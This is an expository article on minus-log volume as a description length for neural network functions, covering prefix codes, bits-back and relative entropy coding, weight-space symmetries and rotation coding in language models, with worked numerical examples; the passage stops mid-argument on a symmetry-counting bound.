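# How many weight settings compute the same function: minus-log volume as a description length for neural networks

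## Weights, functions and code lengths

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights and biases. Training changes these numbers until the network produces the outputs its builders want, such as the names of objects in photographs. The description length of a trained network is the number of bits one person would need to send another for them to reproduce it. This number is of interest because of the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. Under this principle, the preferred explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the length of the explanation itself. If the principle holds for neural networks, a network with a short description should also do well on inputs outside its training data.

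Describing a network's weights is different from describing the function it computes, because many lists of weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more such lists than others. Suppose a sender and receiver share a probability distribution over lists of weights. A function's minus-log volume is minus the base-2 logarithm of the total probability of all the lists that compute it. This is a number of bits, and it is never larger than the number of bits the same distribution gives for any single one of those lists.

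### From weights to functions

Take a network with d input numbers and one layer of k hidden units, which are intermediate values between input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the products and a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

f(x) = a₁σ(b₁·x + c₁) + … + aₖσ(bₖ·x + cₖ)

Here x and each bᵢ are lists of d numbers, and each aᵢ and cᵢ is a single number. A weight setting, or weight vector, assigns a value to each of the k(d + 2) weights and biases. A network with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units has 1,200 weights and biases.

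Once the engineer has chosen d, k and σ, every weight setting yields exactly one function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, call this mapping from weight settings to functions the parameter-function map. They study it because a training algorithm searches among weight settings, but success on new inputs depends only on the function. They identify a function with its outputs on a stated set of inputs, so two weight settings that agree on every picture in a collection compute the same function on that collection, even if they disagree on a picture outside it.

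The map from weight settings to functions is many-to-one. Exchanging hidden units 1 and 2, along with all their weights, changes the list of numbers but not the sum above. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey such changes, which they call symmetries, in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Weight settings are equivalent if they compute the same function, and degeneracy means that a function has many equivalent settings.

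### From probabilities to bits

A code is an agreement between a sender and a receiver about which string of zeros and ones stands for which item. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split a long string into codewords without separators. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives an example in which a is 0, b is 10 and c is 11. A receiver who gets 01011 can only read it as a, b, c.

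In a prefix code, a short codeword rules out many others. If 0 encodes one item, no other codeword can start with 0, which excludes half of all strings. By the Kraft inequality, if item z has a codeword of length L(z), the sum of 2^(−L(z)) over all items is at most 1. Conversely, a prefix code exists for any lengths that satisfy this condition. In the three-letter code the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so adding a fourth letter requires lengthening one of the existing codewords.

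The subject rests on a link between probability distributions and prefix codes. Given any probability distribution P over a countable set of items, there is a prefix code in which item z takes −log₂ P(z) bits, rounded up. An item with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and an item with probability 1/8 takes three. Conversely, every prefix code defines a distribution, though its probabilities may add up to less than 1. Grünwald drops the rounding, which adds at most one bit to a whole message, and allows fractional code lengths such as 1.30 bits. He also stresses that P need not be anyone's belief about where the items come from and can simply be a way of assigning codewords. If the items do come from P, however, no other code has a shorter average length.

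Kolmogorov complexity is a code length that does not require choosing a probability distribution in advance. It is the length of the shortest program that produces an object or, if the object is a function, computes it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object.

To encode weights, the sender and receiver need a probability distribution over weight settings, called the prior. One candidate is the distribution from which engineers draw a network's random starting weights. Weights are real numbers with infinitely many digits, so the sender and receiver must also agree on a grid to round them to. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the choice of grid affects the result. On a given grid, a weight setting θ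 with prior probability p(θ) has a weight-vector code length of −log₂ p(θ).

The same prior also gives every function a probability. The function probability P(f), or volume of f, is the chance that a weight setting drawn at random from the prior computes f:

P(f) = the sum of p(θ) over all weight settings θ that compute f

The minus-log volume of a function f is −log₂ P(f), where P(f) is the sum of the probabilities of the weight settings that compute f. This sum is at least as large as its largest term, so the code length of f is never longer than that of its most probable weight setting. When M equally likely settings compute f, its code length is exactly log₂ M bits shorter than that of any one of them.

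### The two-part message

A description of a network becomes useful for learning when it helps to describe data. In the setting that Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, use, Alice wants to send Bob the labels Y for a set of inputs X that both already have. She first sends a hypothesis h, for example the weights of a network, and then sends the labels in a code built from that network's predictions. The total length is

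−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h)

where α is the prior over hypotheses. A label to which the network gave probability 1/2 adds one bit to the second term, and one to which it gave probability 1/8 adds three. Alice picks the h that makes the total smallest.

The trade-off between the terms guards against overfitting. Grünwald's example is fitting a polynomial to points. A polynomial of high degree can pass through every point, so Alice needs almost no bits to send the points once Bob has the polynomial, but sending its many coefficients takes many bits. A straight line takes few bits to send but leaves large errors for Alice to correct. A polynomial of intermediate degree usually gives the shortest total.

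The weakness is in the term for the hypothesis. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and very short under another, so the procedure risks becoming arbitrary. Much of the later theory, surveyed in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019), grew out of attempts to improve on this "crude" version. The problem is acute for neural networks. In the early 1990s, Hinton and van Camp argued in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the training labels do. A modern network can have far more weights than training examples and still generalise, and if Alice uses a fixed number of bits for each weight, the first part of her message will be much longer than the second.

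### Eighty-one weight settings

A network small enough to count by hand shows how much the price depends on what Alice sends. It has one input, two hidden units, no biases and no nonlinearity:

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x

Each of the four weights is −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3⁴ = 81 weight settings, all equally likely under the prior. Specifying one takes log₂ 81 ≈ 6.34 bits. But the network can compute only five functions, because the coefficient of x is always a whole number from −2 to 2.

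Each unit contributes the product a·b to that coefficient, and there are nine pairs (a, b). Two of them, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have product 1, and another two have product −1. The remaining five contain at least one zero, so their product is 0. The counts for the functions follow from these three numbers:

- For 2x both units must contribute 1, which they can do in 2 × 2 = 4 ways. The count for −2x is the same.
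- For x one unit contributes 1 and the other 0, in 2 × 5 = 10 ways. Either unit can play either part, so there are 20 settings, and again 20 for −x.
- For the function 0 both units can contribute 0, in 5 × 5 = 25 ways, or they can cancel each other, in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. That makes 33.

The counts add up to 81, and each function's share of the total gives its price.

| Function | Weight settings | Share of the 81 | Bits to name the function | Bits saved against one weight setting |
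|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 40.7% | 1.30 | 5.04 |
| x | 20 | 24.7% | 2.02 | 4.32 |
| −x | 20 | 24.7% | 2.02 | 4.32 |
| 2x | 4 | 4.9% | 4.34 | 2.00 |
| −2x | 4 | 4.9% | 4.34 | 2.00 |

The saved bits come from different weight settings that compute the same function. Flipping the signs of both weights in a unit leaves their product unchanged, so each unit with a nonzero product has two equivalent versions, which saves one bit. The function 2x needs both units, so Alice saves two bits. The function x needs only one. Alice saves one bit from that unit's sign flip, one bit because either unit can be the one used, and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits because the other unit can take any of the five weight pairs whose product is zero, for a total of 4.32 bits. A function that leaves part of the network unused therefore has more equivalent settings, and a shorter code, than one that uses all of it.

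Alice needs 6.34 bits on average to send a random draw from this prior if she names the weight setting, and 1.95 bits if she names the function. Yang and colleagues use the general fact in their argument that a quantity determined by the weights can never have a higher entropy, or average ideal code length, than the weights. Alice can get most of the reduction with codewords of whole bits. If she uses 0, 10, 110, 1110 and 1111 for the functions 0, x, −x, 2x and −2x, she sends 2.04 bits on average. Nobody can draw up such a list for a network of ordinary size, so the sender needs a less direct method.

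Minus-log volume is the length of a function under one particular code, which comes from the architecture and the prior. Another code may be shorter for a given function. If Alice and Bob numbered the five functions and treated them as equally likely, each function would take log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, whereas 2x takes 4.34 bits under the prior on weights. By the Kraft inequality, though, no other code can be shorter for all five.

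Alice's choice of function can depend on whether she counts the bits needed to send a weight setting or only those needed to send the function it computes. Suppose she has to send five labels, 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0, all for the input x = 1, and that a hypothesis gives probability 1/2 to the label it predicts and 1/8 to each of the other four possible labels. A correctly predicted label then takes one bit and a wrongly predicted one takes three. The labels take 3 + 6 = 9 bits with the function 2x and 2 + 9 = 11 bits with the function 0. If Alice sends a weight setting, the model adds 6.34 bits in either case, so 2x has the shorter total, 15.34 bits against 17.34. If she counts only the function, the totals are 13.34 bits for 2x and 12.30 for 0, so 0 is shorter. With one more label of 2, 2x is shorter again, at 14.34 bits against 15.30. In this example, counting only the function turns the prior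 on weights into a preference for functions that leave units idle, and a modest amount of data can override that preference.

### One weight vector or the whole set

Several recent papers measure a function by a single weight setting. Shaw and colleagues define the description length of a function as the fewest bits needed to encode a hypothesis that computes it, which in the example above is 6.34 bits for all five functions. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) describes a search among the weight settings that compute a given function for the one whose saved file compresses to the fewest bytes. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses the smallest total size of weights with which a network from a certain family can compute the function. Its main theorem states that, for complex functions, this minimum grows in proportion to the Kolmogorov complexity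 divided by its own logarithm.

Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, consider N equally likely weight settings, M of which fit the training data. They put the information content of such a setting at ln N − ln M and conclude that counting parameters overstates it whenever M is large. These M settings may compute many different functions. If M instead counts only the settings that compute one function, the same formula gives that function's minus-log volume. For the function 0, this is log₂ 81 − log₂ 33 = 1.30 bits.

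The description length of a learned function could be the code length of one weight vector that computes it, or of the whole set of weight vectors that do. The argument for the single vector is that a computer needs one specific weight setting to run, and somebody has to store it. Shaw and colleagues add that redundancy need not spoil a code that uses the setting with the shortest description, since most of a function's equivalent settings can have very long descriptions so long as one has a short one. If a single setting holds nearly all of a function's prior probability, the two measures almost coincide. The argument for the set is that if Bob cares only about outputs, 5.04 of the 6.34 bits that Alice uses to send the function 0 serve only to identify which of 33 networks she has, and no input he tries will ever distinguish them.

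## Sending a function instead of a weight vector

When Alice sends Bob a weight setting, he learns two things: which function her network computes, and which of the equivalent settings she happens to have. The code length splits in the same way. The prior probability of a weight setting θ that computes f is the chance that a random draw computes f, times the chance that the draw is θ given that it computes f:

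p(θ) = P(f) · p(θ | f)

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ p(θ) = −log₂ P(f) − log₂ p(θ | f)

The code length of the weight vector θ equals the minus-log volume of f plus the number of bits needed to single out θ among the weight settings that compute f. For the function x in the network with 81 weight settings, this gives 6.34 = 2.02 + 4.32 bits.

For real-valued weights, the bits needed to single out θ also account for the arbitrary choice of grid. If Alice and Bob halve the grid spacing in a network with 1,200 weights, a weight setting takes 1,200 more bits to send. But if f occupies a region of weight space with positive volume, the number of grid points that compute f grows by a factor of about 2^1,200, so singling out one of them also takes about 1,200 more bits, and the minus-log volume hardly changes.

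*Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (Flamich, 2024) describes arithmetic coding, which builds codewords from cumulative probabilities. With it, Alice could send the function in a message within two bits of the function's minus-log volume. Nobody has these cumulative probabilities for a network of ordinary size, but other methods don't need them and still avoid the extra bits for singling out θ.

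### Shared random draws

Alice and Bob agree on a random number generator and a seed, the number that starts it. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so both can draw the same weight settings θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on from the prior. Alice checks the draws in order until she finds one that computes f, then sends Bob its position N. Bob regenerates draw N and runs it. Its weights generally differ from Alice's own, but they compute the same function.

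Each draw computes f with probability P(f), so Alice needs 1/P(f) draws on average to find f, and writing down a number of that size takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. In the small network, she needs 81/4 = 20.25 draws on average to find the function 2x, so the minus-log volume of 2x is log₂ 20.25, or about 4.34 bits.

Alice may be unlucky and need more draws than this. Bernstein and Yue bound this risk with Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative has at most a one in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000 times its average. Since 1,000 is less than 2^10, the position fits into log₂(1/P) + 10 bits with a probability above 99.9%. This bound is loose because Markov's inequality uses only the average. Three extra bits are enough, because the chance that 8/P(f) draws in a row all miss f is at most about e^(−8), or one in 3,000.

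Bernstein and Yue state the result for all the weight settings that fit a training set, so Alice stops at the first draw that fits. The message is shorter because more weight settings qualify, but Bob's function may differ from Alice's outside the training data.

Bob also needs the seed, typically only 32 or 64 bits, and a way to tell where the number N ends. A standard prefix code for whole numbers uses about 2 log₂ log₂ N bits for this, or roughly 20 bits if N is 1,000 bits long.

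The serious problem is that the search takes too long. A function with a minus-log volume of 100 bits takes about 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 draws to find, or 40 trillion years at a billion draws per second. If the generator can only produce its numbers in order, Bob has to run through the same 1/P(f) draws, so a 100-bit message is impossible to decode in practice. Some generators can jump directly to draw N, which makes decoding quick, but Alice still has to search. She already has a network that computes f, but she can't use it to predict where in the random sequence an equivalent one will appear.

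Suppose a procedure examines the shared draws one by one and picks one so that the choice follows a given target distribution. Flamich proves that the average number of draws it needs is at least the largest ratio of a setting's target probability to its prior probability. If the target is the prior restricted to the settings that compute f, this ratio is 1/P(f) for each of those settings, which is also the average number of draws Alice's simple search needs. No procedure of this kind can therefore use fewer draws on average than hers, and a faster method has to exploit some structure in the particular problem.

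### Bits back

Alice can avoid the search if she has another message to send. She transmits a complete weight setting at its full code length and encodes part of that message in her choice among equivalent settings.

The four weight settings that compute 2x differ only in the signs of the two hidden units. Suppose Alice also wants to send Bob a file whose next two bits are 1 and 0. She uses the first bit to choose the signs in unit 1 and the second to choose the signs in unit 2, with 1 meaning negative. This gives (−1, −1) for unit 1 and (1, 1) for unit 2, and sending these weights takes 6.34 bits. Bob multiplies out the weights to find that the function is 2x, then reads 1 and 0 from the signs. Alice no longer has to send those two bits of the file, so sending the function takes a net 6.34 − 2 = 4.34 bits.

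The number of equivalent settings need not be a power of two. A well-compressed file looks like a series of fair coin tosses, and Flamich explains that running a prefix code's decoder on such a file produces a random item from the distribution the code is built on. If Alice uses a code built on p(θ | f), the decoder uses up about −log₂ p(θ | f) bits of her file and returns a weight setting that computes f. She sends this setting with a code built on the prior. Bob identifies f from the setting, then encodes the setting with the code for p(θ | f), which recovers the bits the decoder used up. The net message length is −log₂ p(θ) + log₂ p(θ | f), which equals −log₂ P(f) by the identity above.

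This is a special case of an older argument. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to a 1990 scheme by Chris Wallace, and Hinton and van Camp gave it the name "bits back". In Hinton and van Camp's version, Alice's training algorithm produces a probability distribution Q over weight settings instead of a single one, and she wants to send Bob labels, as in the two-part message. The steps are:

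1. Alice uses a supply of random bits to pick a precise weight setting from Q, with each weight rounded to a fine tolerance t.
2. She sends this setting with a code built on the prior.
3. She sends corrections that turn the network's outputs into the true labels.
4. Bob, who now has the labels, runs the same training algorithm and arrives at the same Q.
5. From Q and the setting he received, Bob works out which random bits Alice used in step 1. She can therefore subtract them from the cost.

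For a single weight, suppose the prior is a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Q is a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and t is 0.001. Sending a value drawn from Q takes 11.48 bits on average. Choosing the value uses 8.69 random bits, which Bob recovers, so the net length is 2.79 bits. Halving t adds one bit to both the 11.48 and the 8.69, so the difference stays the same.

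The net cost is the relative entropy of Q from the prior, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence and written KL(Q‖p). It is the average, over draws from Q, of the base-2 logarithm of Q's probability divided by the prior's. Its link to volume is simple. If every setting in Q computes the same function f, then

KL(Q‖p) = −log₂ P(f) + KL(Q‖p(· | f))

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if Q spreads over all the equivalent settings in the same proportions as the prior. Minus-log volume is therefore the shortest net message length that bits-back coding can reach for a function. If Alice used a Q that covered only two of the 20 settings for x, she would get back one bit, and her net message length would be 5.34 bits instead of 2.02. A bell curve centred on one trained network also gives a longer message than necessary, because it leaves out nearly all the copies in which hidden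 units have swapped places.

If Alice is interested only in the labels, Q can also include settings that compute different functions. Honkela and Valpola show that the Q with the shortest total message is then the Bayesian posterior, which weights each setting by its prior probability times the probability it gives to the labels. The total length becomes minus the logarithm of the labels' average probability under the prior. For the labels 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0 from the earlier example, this is 11.65 bits, compared with 12.30 when Alice named the best single function. Naming one function takes extra bits because the five labels do not determine which function produced them.

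The weakness of bits-back coding is that it helps only if the recovered bits are useful to the recipient. If Alice wants to send one network and nothing else, she has to pick the setting with arbitrary bits. Bob recovers those bits, but Alice has still sent him 6.34 bits. Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018) raise this objection about compressing models in *Minimal Random Code Learning*. Someone who wants to store a network and discard its training data has no obvious use for the recovered bits. In Hinton and van Camp's version, that person could not even recover the bits, because reconstructing Q requires the labels.

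The problem shrinks when there are many networks to send, because the bits that choose the setting for one network can come from the compressed description of the previous one. A hundred copies of the small network, all computing x, would take 6.34 bits for the first and 2.02 for each of the others, or about 206 bits in total instead of 634.

Bob also has to know p(θ | f), so he must know which settings are equivalent to the one he received. This is easy with 81 settings but impossible with millions of weights. The sender and receiver can therefore use only the equivalences they know about, such as the rotations that Flamich and Jiajun He used to recover some of the bits in large language models.

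### Encoding one random sample

Relative entropy coding removes the need for a second message. Alice again has a distribution Q over acceptable weight settings, and Bob should end up with one setting drawn from Q, but it doesn't matter which one. Flamich, who coined the name, shows that if Alice and Bob share random numbers, the message can be about KL(Q‖p) + log₂(KL(Q‖p) + 1) bits long, plus a few more bits. When the relative entropy is 1,000 bits, the logarithmic term is about 10 bits.

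For some distributions, every scheme needs the logarithmic term. However, Flamich also derives a sharper lower bound, which he calls the channel simulation divergence. If Q is the prior restricted to the settings that compute f, this bound is exactly −log₂ P(f), so it does not require an extra logarithmic term for sending a single function.

Havasi and colleagues turned the idea into a method for compressing neural networks, called minimal random code learning. They train a distribution Q, made up of a bell curve for each weight, and penalize its relative entropy from the prior p to trade message length against accuracy. To send a sample from Q, Alice draws K = 2^KL(Q‖p) weight settings from the prior with the shared generator. She scores each one by dividing its probability under Q by its probability under the prior, and picks one at random with chances proportional to the scores. She sends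 its position in the list, which takes KL(Q‖p) bits.

The sample follows Q only approximately, since Alice chooses from a finite list. The error shrinks as she lengthens the list beyond K, and it is small when the scores don't vary too much between draws. Havasi and colleagues acknowledge that a list of exactly K settings is at the edge of what their theorem supports, but report that it worked very well in their experiments.

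Searching for all the weights at once would be as hopeless as before, because their smallest network takes up about 12,000 bits and Alice would have to draw about 2^12,000 settings. They instead split the weights at random into blocks and encode each block separately. With 20 bits per block, there are about 600 blocks, and each needs about a million draws. After fixing a block, they continue training the remaining weights, which can then compensate for an unlucky choice in that block.

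They tested the method on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and VGG-16, a larger one they used to classify small colour photographs. The table compares their method with Bayesian Compression, a 2017 method by Louizos, Ullrich and Welling that also trains a distribution over weights but then stores a single fixed setting.

| Network | Version | Size | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
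| LeNet-5 | Uncompressed | 1,720 kB | 0.7% |
| LeNet-5 | Bayesian Compression | 2.3 kB | 1.0% |
| LeNet-5 | Minimal random code learning, lowest error | 3.03 kB | 0.69% |
| LeNet-5 | Minimal random code learning, smallest size | 1.52 kB | 0.96% |
| VGG-16 | Uncompressed | 60 MB | 6.5% |
| VGG-16 | Bayesian Compression | 525 kB | 9.2% |
| VGG-16 | Minimal random code learning, lowest error | 384 kB | 6.57% |
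| VGG-16 | Minimal random code learning, smallest size | 135 kB | 10.0% |

These results show that the redundancy among good weight settings can save real storage, at least in networks of this size, but they don't measure minus-log volume. Havasi and colleagues took the figures for the rival methods from the original papers, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. They also forced groups of weights to share values, which they estimate improved the compression by a factor of about 1.5. More importantly, Bob receives a network that is about as accurate as the original but doesn't compute the same function. The bell curves cover only one region of weight space, and the prior's standard deviations came from the same training run as the network.

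With blocks, a scheme that delivered exact samples would have to add the logarithmic term to every block, which is more than 4 bits at 20 bits per block. Havasi and colleagues avoid this by sending fixed-length positions and accepting approximate samples. Flamich names two further obstacles to practical use. No fast general algorithm exists for the most useful case, which involves many Gaussian variables at once, and the decoder can produce complete nonsense if its random numbers fall out of step with the encoder's.

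### The case for one weight vector

People usually send a network as a compressed weight file. Bob can unpack the file and run the network without a search, a second message or a synchronized generator. Alice knows the exact length of this description from the file size, whereas she has to estimate the minus-log volume of a trained network.

The file size also gives guarantees about performance on new data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sets out a bound that holds for any prior P over a countable collection of hypotheses, provided that nobody chooses the prior by looking at the training data. For n independent training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

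true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If the compressed file for the hypothesis h takes C bits, a suitable prior makes ln(1/P(h)) at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. Anyone can therefore train a network with any algorithm, measure its training error and compressed file size, and substitute both into the formula.

Suppose a classifier takes up 12,000 bits, about the size of the smallest LeNet-5 above, and was trained on 60,000 examples. With δ = 0.05, its true error is at most 26 percentage points above its training error. This guarantee is loose, but it rules out a classifier that has only memorised its examples. For the uncompressed 1,720 kB file, the limit would be 890 percentage points above the training error, which rules out nothing. Wilson reports that bounds of this kind are informative even for models with billions of weights, including language models. Bounds based on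 volume have a similar form, but evaluating them requires an estimate of the volume.

Weight settings that compute the same function can also learn differently when trained further. In the small network, listing the weights as (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂), the settings (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1) both compute x. The usual training algorithms adjust each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the output. In (1, 1, 0, 0), a small change to a₂ or b₂ alone has no effect, so both stay at 0 however long training goes on. In (1, 1, 0, 1), changing a₂ does change the output, so unit 2 can learn. If Bob intends to train the network further, a code that sends him an arbitrary equivalent setting may give him one that learns differently from Alice's.

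Honkela and Valpola also object that, in model comparison, averaging over the whole prior can favour a model merely because its symmetries provide many versions of the same solution, although people use only one in practice. This is a good objection if the plan is to store an ordinary weight file, because that file contains the bits that the symmetries could have saved. It is weaker against volume as a theoretical measure of a function, since shared random draws do reach the shorter length, even though finding a match takes too long in practice.

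For some networks the compressed file may even be shorter than the minus-log volume, because a file compressor can encode zeros and repeated values in fewer bits.

### A ceiling on Kolmogorov complexity

The shared-draw code is nearly a computer program. It consists of the seed, the position N, and a fixed routine that draws networks, and it outputs a network that computes f. Bernstein and Yue conclude from this that, given a good pseudorandom generator, their information measure is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of typical solutions.

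The bound for a single function doesn't require a generator. A program can go through every weight setting on the grid, add up the prior probability of each function, build a prefix code from the totals, and output the function that belongs to a given codeword. It would take extremely long to run, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. The complexity of f is therefore at most −log₂ P(f), plus the bits needed to describe the architecture, the grid, the prior and the inputs on which networks have to agree, plus a small constant.

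The converse does not hold, because a function with a short description can have a large minus-log volume. If the small network has k hidden units instead of two, with weights of −1, 0 or 1 as before, it computes the function kx only when every unit contributes 1. Each unit does so with probability 2/9, so the minus-log volume of kx is k log₂(9/2), or about 2.17k bits. For k = 1,000 that is about 2,170 bits, while a program that multiplies its input by 1,000 needs only about 10 bits for the number and a fixed amount for the rest.

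Such cases are rare among functions drawn at random from the prior. If the shortest program for f, written in a prefix code, has length L and is more than c bits shorter than the minus-log volume, then P(f) < 2^(−c) · 2^(−L). By the Kraft inequality, the terms 2^(−L) sum to at most 1, so the total probability of all such functions is below 2^(−c), which is less than one in a million for a gap of 20 bits. However, a trained network is not a random draw from the prior, so its function could be one of the exceptions.

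## Symmetries shared by almost all weight settings

In a given architecture, nearly every weight setting has others that compute the same function, whatever the network has learned. These equivalents come from symmetries that follow from the architecture alone, so this part of the redundancy is the easiest to count in bits.

### Four kinds of symmetry

Reordering the hidden units of a layer, together with the weights that multiply their outputs in the next layer, leaves the network's function unchanged because it only reorders the terms of a sum. A layer of n units has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orderings, and a network with several hidden layers has the product of these numbers.

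Sign flips are available when the nonlinear function is tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). It follows that

a·tanh(b·x + c) = (−a)·tanh(−b·x − c)

Each unit therefore has two versions, and a layer of n units has 2ⁿ.

Many modern networks use the ReLU function instead, which is max(0, z). Multiplying its input by a positive number s multiplies its output by s, so

a·max(0, b·x + c) = (a/s)·max(0, s·b·x + s·c)

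Since s can be any positive number, each hidden unit has a continuous curve of equivalent weights, or one free direction.

The largest family of symmetries appears where a network multiplies two weight matrices with no nonlinear function in between. For any invertible matrix M, W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁), because M⁻¹M cancels. If k units lie between the two matrices, M has k² free numbers. Rotations, the special case in which M preserves lengths, have k(k − 1)/2. Some nonlinear functions that act on a whole layer at once allow rotations but not other invertible changes.

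Language models contain such products in their attention layers, which compute how strongly each word in a text should influence the others. In these layers, a query matrix multiplies a key matrix, and a value matrix multiplies an output matrix. Zhao and colleagues point out that each pair allows its own invertible change in each of the parallel units, or heads, that make up the layer. In a layer with 12 heads, where each head has four matrices of 768 by 64 weights, the two changes have 2 × 64² = 8,192 free numbers per head, about 4% of the head's 196,608 weights. Reordering the 12 heads also leaves the function unchanged, which adds log₂(12!) ≈ 29 bits.

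Other parts of an architecture can remove symmetries. For example, a residual network has shortcuts that add a block's input directly to its output. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, explain that reordering or rescaling the output units then requires doing the same to the input units. Only the units inside the block can still be reordered and rescaled independently.

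### Counting the savings in bits

These symmetries differ greatly in size. If the incoming weights of 1,024 hidden units form a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, the matrix takes 16.8 million bits at 16 bits per weight.

| Symmetry of 1,024 hidden units | Free choices | Approximate bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1,024! orderings | 8,770 |
| Sign flips (tanh) | 2^1,024 sign patterns | 1,024 |
| Positive rescaling (ReLU) | 1,024 numbers | 16,400 |
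| Rotation | 523,776 numbers | 8.4 million |
| Any invertible change | 1,048,576 numbers | 16.8 million |

The last three figures are rough because they are calculated as if a free number saved as many bits as it takes to store a weight. The actual saving depends on the prior and on how finely Alice rounds. Without a prior to limit it, positive rescaling makes the volume of equivalent settings infinite.

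The units of a layer of width 1,024 can be permuted in 1,024! ways, which saves 8.6 bits per unit, a small amount next to the 16,384 bits that each unit's incoming weights take. Invertible linear changes save far more because the number of free choices grows with the square of the width, as the number of weights does. Two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices with no nonlinearity between them take 33.6 million bits, and half of these are redundant because the product of the two matrices is a single matrix of the same size.

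Alice can save the bits due to permutations without bits-back coding. She and Bob can agree that she always lists the units in increasing order of bias. Bob then knows that each bias is at least as large as the one before, and a code that uses this fact is shorter by log₂(1,024!) bits if no two units are identical.

### Rotation coding in language models

Rotations are harder to exploit because there is no simple way to put them in order. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) uses bits-back coding to exploit them in language models that another method, SliceGPT, has already made smaller. SliceGPT rotates the signals inside a model so that the least important directions line up with particular rows and columns of the weight matrices, then deletes those rows and columns. It also adds a matrix to each of the model's shortcuts. A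 standard language model lacks the rotational symmetry this coding needs because its shortcuts pass signals on unchanged, but the added matrices can absorb any rotation.

Their procedure treats the model as a sequence of blocks:

1. Alice first rotates the whole model to a standard orientation, in which the columns of certain weight matrices W are perpendicular to each other.
2. For each such matrix, she takes some bits off the end of the message she has written so far and decodes them into a random rotation Q.
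3. She adds the rotated matrix WQ to the message, plus one sign bit per dimension.
4. Bob computes the eigenvectors of (WQ)ᵀ(WQ), which with the sign bits tell him Q. He undoes the rotation, then encodes Q again to recover the bits that Alice took off.

Bits-back coding is useful even to someone who sends only one network, because the recovered bits describe other parts of that network. The model's embedding table, which turns words into lists of numbers, supplies the first bits.

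He and colleagues tested the scheme on five models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights. The table gives the storage saved as a percentage of the original model's size.

| Model | Pruning alone, 20% of directions removed | With rotation coding | Extra saving | Extra saving, 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 9.53% | 13.77% | 4.24 points | 3.28 points |
| OPT-2.7B | 9.19% | 13.84% | 4.65 points | 3.55 points |
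| OPT-6.7B | 9.29% | 14.07% | 4.78 points | 3.66 points |
| OPT-13B | 9.18% | 14.01% | 4.83 points | 3.68 points |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.38% | 14.13% | 4.75 points | 3.64 points |

The models perform almost as well as before. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.75 to 10.77 for OPT-13B and from 6.86 to 6.98 for Llama-2-7B with 20% of directions removed. The small changes arise because Alice and Bob store each rotated weight in only 16 bits, so Bob recovers Q slightly inaccurately. Alice can predict his errors by running the decoder herself, and she sends corrections for the largest ones. The code also uses the same number of bits for every number, so an error in one weight doesn't garble everything after it.

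The theoretical saving is larger than the measured one. If SliceGPT keeps a fraction r of D directions, He and colleagues count 6rD² + 2(rD)² numbers in a block, of which two rotations save rD(rD − 1), or a share of about r/(6 + 2r). This is 10.5% when r is 0.8. They attribute the gap mainly to the embedding table and output layer, where the method saves nothing. But their count also treats all six weight matrices as equally large, while in the OPT models two are four times as wide as the others. Correcting for this makes the share r/(12 + 2r), or 5.9%, close to the 5.3% they measured for the pruned OPT-13B file.

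Some of this saving only offsets storage that the pruning added. SliceGPT adds 2(rD)² numbers to each block for the shortcuts, and rotation coding saves about half of them. The experiment still shows that a model file can contain hundreds of megabytes of redundancy and that a consumer-grade processor can remove it.

### The symmetry-counting bound

Researchers have also hoped that symmetries would explain why a network with more weights than training examples can avoid memorising the examples. If a typical weight setting that fits the data contains fewer bits of information than the training labels, it cannot have memorised all the labels. Bernstein and Yue present a 1988 argument of this type by John Denker and Ben Wittner.

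Suppose the network has N weights of w bits each, and every one of the 2^(wN) weight settings is equally likely. Suppose also that at least one setting fits the training data. Every reordering of its hidden units then fits too, since it computes the same function. With hidden layers of widths d₁, d₂ and so on, this gives at least d₁! × d₂! × … fitting settings, if no two units in a layer are identical. The probability that a random setting fits the data is therefore at least

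(d₁! × d₂! × …) / 2^(wN)

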